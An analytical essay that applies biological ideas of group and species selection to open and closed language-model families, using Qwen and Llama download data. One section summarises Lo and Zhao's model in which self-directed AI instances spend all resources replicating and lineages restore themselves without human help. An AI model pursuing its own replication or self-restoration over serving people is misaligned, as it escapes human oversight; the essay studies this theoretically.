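*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when each had roughly 325 million downloads. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million and Llama 476 million. Qwen's share of newly derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

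Later counts cover different models and periods but show a similar gap. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for 2026 alone, according to *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Google had 418 million and Meta had 227 million, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face also counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama, and about 200 more appear every day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derived models.

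Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and then serve it to millions of people. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Meta's share of the text processed by open models there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most-used open models each month, so a share of zero means that no Llama model made the top ten.

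Closed families have no public record comparable to that of open families. Nobody outside Anthropic can download Claude's weights or publish a modified version, so the family succeeds by gaining customers and the computing power to serve them. OpenAI is a mixed case because it has also released two open models, called gpt-oss. The smaller one had 68 million downloads by May 2026.

### Births, offspring and extinctions

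Most of the 200 or so models that people derive from Qwen each day enlarge the Qwen family without starting a new one, as a calf enlarges a herd. For Qwen to have an offspring family, somebody would have to start from a Qwen model and build a separate series with its own name and successors. A family can also begin without a parent, when a company trains its first model from scratch.

A model can have parents in two families. DeepSeek made the popular model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by distilling its own model R1 into a Qwen model. Families defined by name can also differ from the family trees on Hugging Face, which record models built from other models. If Alibaba trains a new generation of Qwen from random weights, that generation inherits the previous one's name and recipe but not its weights.

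Extinction is harder to define. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes 2025 as the year that "saw the end of Llama". Llama had lost its place as the default choice, but developers were still basing about one in nine new derived models on Meta's models in February 2026. For questions about selection, it seems best to call a family extinct once nobody builds on it, even if many copies of its files survive.

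### How selection can act above the organism

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two processes that biologists have both called group selection. In the first, biologists count individuals, and groups matter because an individual's group affects how many offspring it has. In the second, biologists count groups, and a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces.

Poultry breeders have used the first kind of group selection. Selecting the best individual layers had stopped working well because the hens fought, so breeders began selecting whole groups that got along. Egg production rose by up to 60% in six generations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The breeders wanted better hens, and the groups mattered because they affected the hens.

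The two ways of counting can favour different families. Suppose family A has ten models, each with 30 derived models, none of which starts a new family. Family B has four models, each with ten derived models, and two of those 40 start new families. A does better if we count offspring per model (30 against ten), but B does better if we count new families (two against none). The published figures on Qwen and Llama all count derived models, so they can't show that families are being selected as families.

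Species selection is usually of the second kind. Among the volutes, a group of sea snails, some species tolerated many environments and had larvae that drifted in the plankton. Others were specialists that brooded their young, so their populations easily became isolated and split into new species. The specialists went extinct more often, but new specialist species formed even faster, and eventually only specialists remained.

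The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba held that species selection requires an emergent character, meaning one that arises from how a species' members are organised, such as the way its populations are distributed. An aggregate character, such as average shell length, is just a statistic about the members and would not qualify. On this view, brooding belongs to individual snails, so the volutes show a by-product of how individuals raise their young rather than species selection.

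Lloyd and Gould (1993), in *Species selection on variability*, thought this test too strict because it requires a species-level adaptation as evidence of species selection. They proposed a test based on fitness instead. A biologist first explains as much as possible by selection among individuals. If a trait of the species still affects the species' success after that, selection is acting on species too, even if the trait is only an aggregate one.

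Genetic variability is their main example. It is an aggregate trait, but a varied species is more likely to include some members that can cope when conditions change. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the specialist volutes succeeded because frequent splitting gave the whole lineage more variability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the definition of species selection that scientists now widely accept is consistent with their approach.

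### Does the family matter, or only its members?

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and a licence that lets people use and alter the models freely. These could all be traits of the family, but the two tests give different results for them.

A range of sizes is a trait of the family, since no single model has one. But Vrba's test would exclude it as an emergent character because it is a statistic about the members, like variability in a species. How well the sizes work together is a better candidate. theCUBE Research points out that developers can start with a small model on their own machine and move to a large hosted one without leaving the family. A licence belongs to each model separately, even if all the models in a family have the same one.

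Lloyd and Gould's test is whether a model gains from its family after we allow for its own qualities. Suppose two models are the same size, score equally well and have the same licence, but one belongs to a family with eight sizes and the other has no relatives. If developers build 500 new models from the first and 200 from the second, and this pattern holds across many such pairs, models gain from their families. If the numbers are usually equal, families succeed only because their members are good.

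Nobody has published this comparison, but download figures give some indication. Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026. The table adds up the Qwen and Llama models on those lists.

| Size in billions of weights | Qwen downloads (millions) | Llama downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 186 | 0 |
| 1–5 | 681 | 163 |
| 7–9 | 292 | 268 |
| 10–50 | 111 | 33 |
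| 50–100 | 28 | 48 |
| Over 100 | 19 | 25 |

About 90% of Qwen's lead over Llama in downloads comes from models with 5 billion weights or fewer. The two families are nearly level between 7 and 9 billion, and Llama is ahead above 50 billion, though some of its models have been available for longer. Qwen's range of sizes therefore seems to explain much of its total. But this doesn't show that the small models benefited from the larger ones. Small models take little computing power to run, and a company that released only small ones might have done just as well.

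Other evidence suggests that a model doesn't need to belong to a broad family to be widely downloaded. Lambert and Brand score each model by dividing its downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. A week after release, the larger gpt-oss model scored 19 and a Qwen3.5 model of similar size scored 7, although gpt-oss came in only two sizes. OpenAI's fame probably helped, which would be an advantage of the company more than of the family.

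How easy a model is to modify seems to affect how many derivatives it has more than how much it is used. In June 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6% of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter, but few people built on them compared with Qwen. Both are very large, which makes them expensive to fine-tune. Size is a trait of individual models, however, so a family of small models would be easier to modify even if its members had nothing else in common.

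The quality of individual models may also explain more of a family's adoption than it first appears to. Lambert and Brand note that people tend to choose the best model available, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, and total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones the following summer. So far, the evidence that families have traits of their own is stronger than the evidence that those traits are under selection.

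### When a whole lineage can fail at once

Lo and Zhao describe how variety can protect AI systems when conditions change, as it can protect a species. They treat an instance as the individual and define it as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as a model family or the models from one training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between a few months and a year.

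Instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. In a hypothetical example, lineages A and B each start with 100 instances, and a failure occurs in one period in ten.

| | Lineage A | Lineage B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies in a normal period by | 2 | 1.8 |
| Multiplies in a failure period by | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Average multiplier | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Instances after nine normal periods | 51,200 | 19,836 |
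| Instances after a failure in the tenth | 512 | 9,918 |
| Long-run growth per period | 1.18 | 1.58 |

A has the higher average and is well ahead until the failure, which destroys 99% of its instances. The ordinary average is misleading because growth compounds. Over ten periods, A doubles nine times and falls to 1% of its size once, so it multiplies by 2⁹ × 0.01, or 5.12, which is about 1.18 per period. B multiplies by about 99, or 1.58 per period. The order of the periods doesn't change these totals.

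Lo and Zhao use this principle to ask when selection would favour AI that helps people. In their model, a helpful instance uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses all of them to replicate. Helpful instances therefore multiply more slowly in normal times, but after a failure people may choose to restore the instances that helped them.

Suppose failures come once in 20 generations and helping costs an instance 10% of its resources. If lineages can't restore themselves and people restore only helpful instances, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when half its instances are helpful. A lineage with no helpful instances would disappear at the first failure, and one with only helpful instances would grow too slowly between failures. If people misjudge one instance in ten, the best share of helpful instances falls to about 38%.

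By Lloyd and Gould's test, this is selection among individuals that share a risk. One could read it as selection of whole lineages, because an instance's average number of offspring wouldn't predict that B overtakes A. But in Lo and Zhao's model, how many offspring an instance has depends on its own action, on how people respond to it and on whether there has been a failure, not on what the other instances in its lineage do. Lineages also never produce new lineages.

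Biologists explain delayed sprouting in some desert plants in the same way. Only some of a plant's seeds sprout each year, so it produces fewer seedlings in good years, but a drought can't kill all its offspring. The explanation requires only an inherited trait and weather that affects all the plants, not selection of groups.

A family could still have a relevant trait of its own. If its members used different weights and ran on different machines, a single fault would stop fewer of them. Lo and Zhao's model excludes this possibility because every failure in the model hits all instances of all lineages at once.

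An appendix covers lineages whose instances all act together, so in any generation either all of them help or none do. Such a lineage can't hedge by mixing the two behaviours, and selection favours one extreme or the other. With the same failure rate and cost as before, and perfect judgement by humans, selection favours full helpfulness when a lineage's ability to restore itself is below about 16% of what humans can do for it, and no helpfulness above that. When instances act independently, some helpfulness survives until that ability reaches about 53%. A lineage that acts together is more like a single individual, and in this model that makes helpfulness harder to sustain.

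The model also suggests that this kind of selection can be slow. In three simulated cases, populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach the best mixture. Even with a new generation every three months, 600 generations would take 150 years, and the oldest of today's model families have existed for less than a decade.

### Persistence without descent

Lo and Zhao's model assumes that AI systems reproduce. Rainey (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that current language models persist through retraining and updates without having offspring in the Darwinian sense. Changes that improve performance carry over into the next version, a process he compares to Lamarckian inheritance. On this view, the Qwen family is more like one person who keeps learning than a line of parents and children.

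Rainey's description fits closed families best, because a new version of Claude usually replaces the old one instead of competing with it for long. It fits open families less well, because thousands of people independently copy and alter the same Qwen model. But most of the altered copies are new members of the same family, so Rainey could accept that open models have offspring and still deny that families do.

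One reply is that selection doesn't require offspring. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard has argued that fitness should measure how well a lineage persists. He had in mind organisms such as aspen clones, which can succeed for thousands of years mainly by growing. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has argued that selection can work through survival alone, and applied the idea to life on Earth as a whole. An older precedent is a definition that Lloyd and Gould's paper borrows from the geneticist J. M. Thoday, who defined the fitness of a "unit of evolution" as its chance of still having descendants after a very long time, such as 100 million years.

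Suppose there are 100 model families, and none ever produces another. Half release new models often and have a 10% chance of dying out each year, while the other half release them rarely and have a 30% chance. After five years, about 30 of the frequent releasers and eight of the others remain. The frequent releasers' share has risen from 50% to 78% through differences in survival alone. Doolittle adds that survivors have more time to acquire further traits that help them last. For example, a family that survives its first five years might then adopt a looser licence that keeps developers interested.

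Critics object that this makes selection too easy to find. On a beach of granite and sandstone pebbles, the granite lasts longer and its share rises, but few biologists would say the pebbles evolve by natural selection. Dawkins raised a similar objection to the idea that the Earth regulates itself like an organism, on the grounds that there had never been a population of rival planets for selection to act on.

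In practice, a population that only shrinks also has fewer and fewer chances to improve. A bacterium with a useful mutation can leave a million descendants, each of which might acquire another, whereas a model family that can't reproduce remains one family even if it acquires a useful trait. Survival alone can therefore favour existing traits but is much less likely to build a complex adaptation step by step.

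The small number of model families seems a serious limitation on treating them as units of selection. Lambert and Brand classify open language models from 24 organisations. If five of those organisations dropped out, luck could easily explain which ones. Successful features can spread without any family having offspring, because families copy them from one another, but in that case the features multiply and the families carry them.

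### The firm behind the family

Many traits that people attribute to a model family are decisions by its developer. Alibaba, for example, decides how often to release Qwen models, in which sizes and under what licence. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that organisations that develop and deploy AI may affect selection in ways their model omits. It may therefore be the firm that succeeds or fails, with the family as one of its products.

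A firm and its model families can fare differently, however. Llama lost its lead while Meta remained one of the world's largest companies, so Meta's wealth was not enough to keep the family popular. Google has an open family, Gemma, and a closed one, Gemini. If one succeeded while the other declined, the cause could hardly be a trait of the whole firm, such as its wealth or reputation. The case for treating the firm as the interactor would be stronger if a firm's families usually succeeded or declined together.

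Firms don't ordinarily reproduce, but an interactor doesn't need offspring as long as its success causes something else to be copied. When a model family does well, other firms may imitate its licence, range of sizes or training methods. Competition between firms would then select among ways of making models, which could spread even if the firm that invented them went bankrupt.
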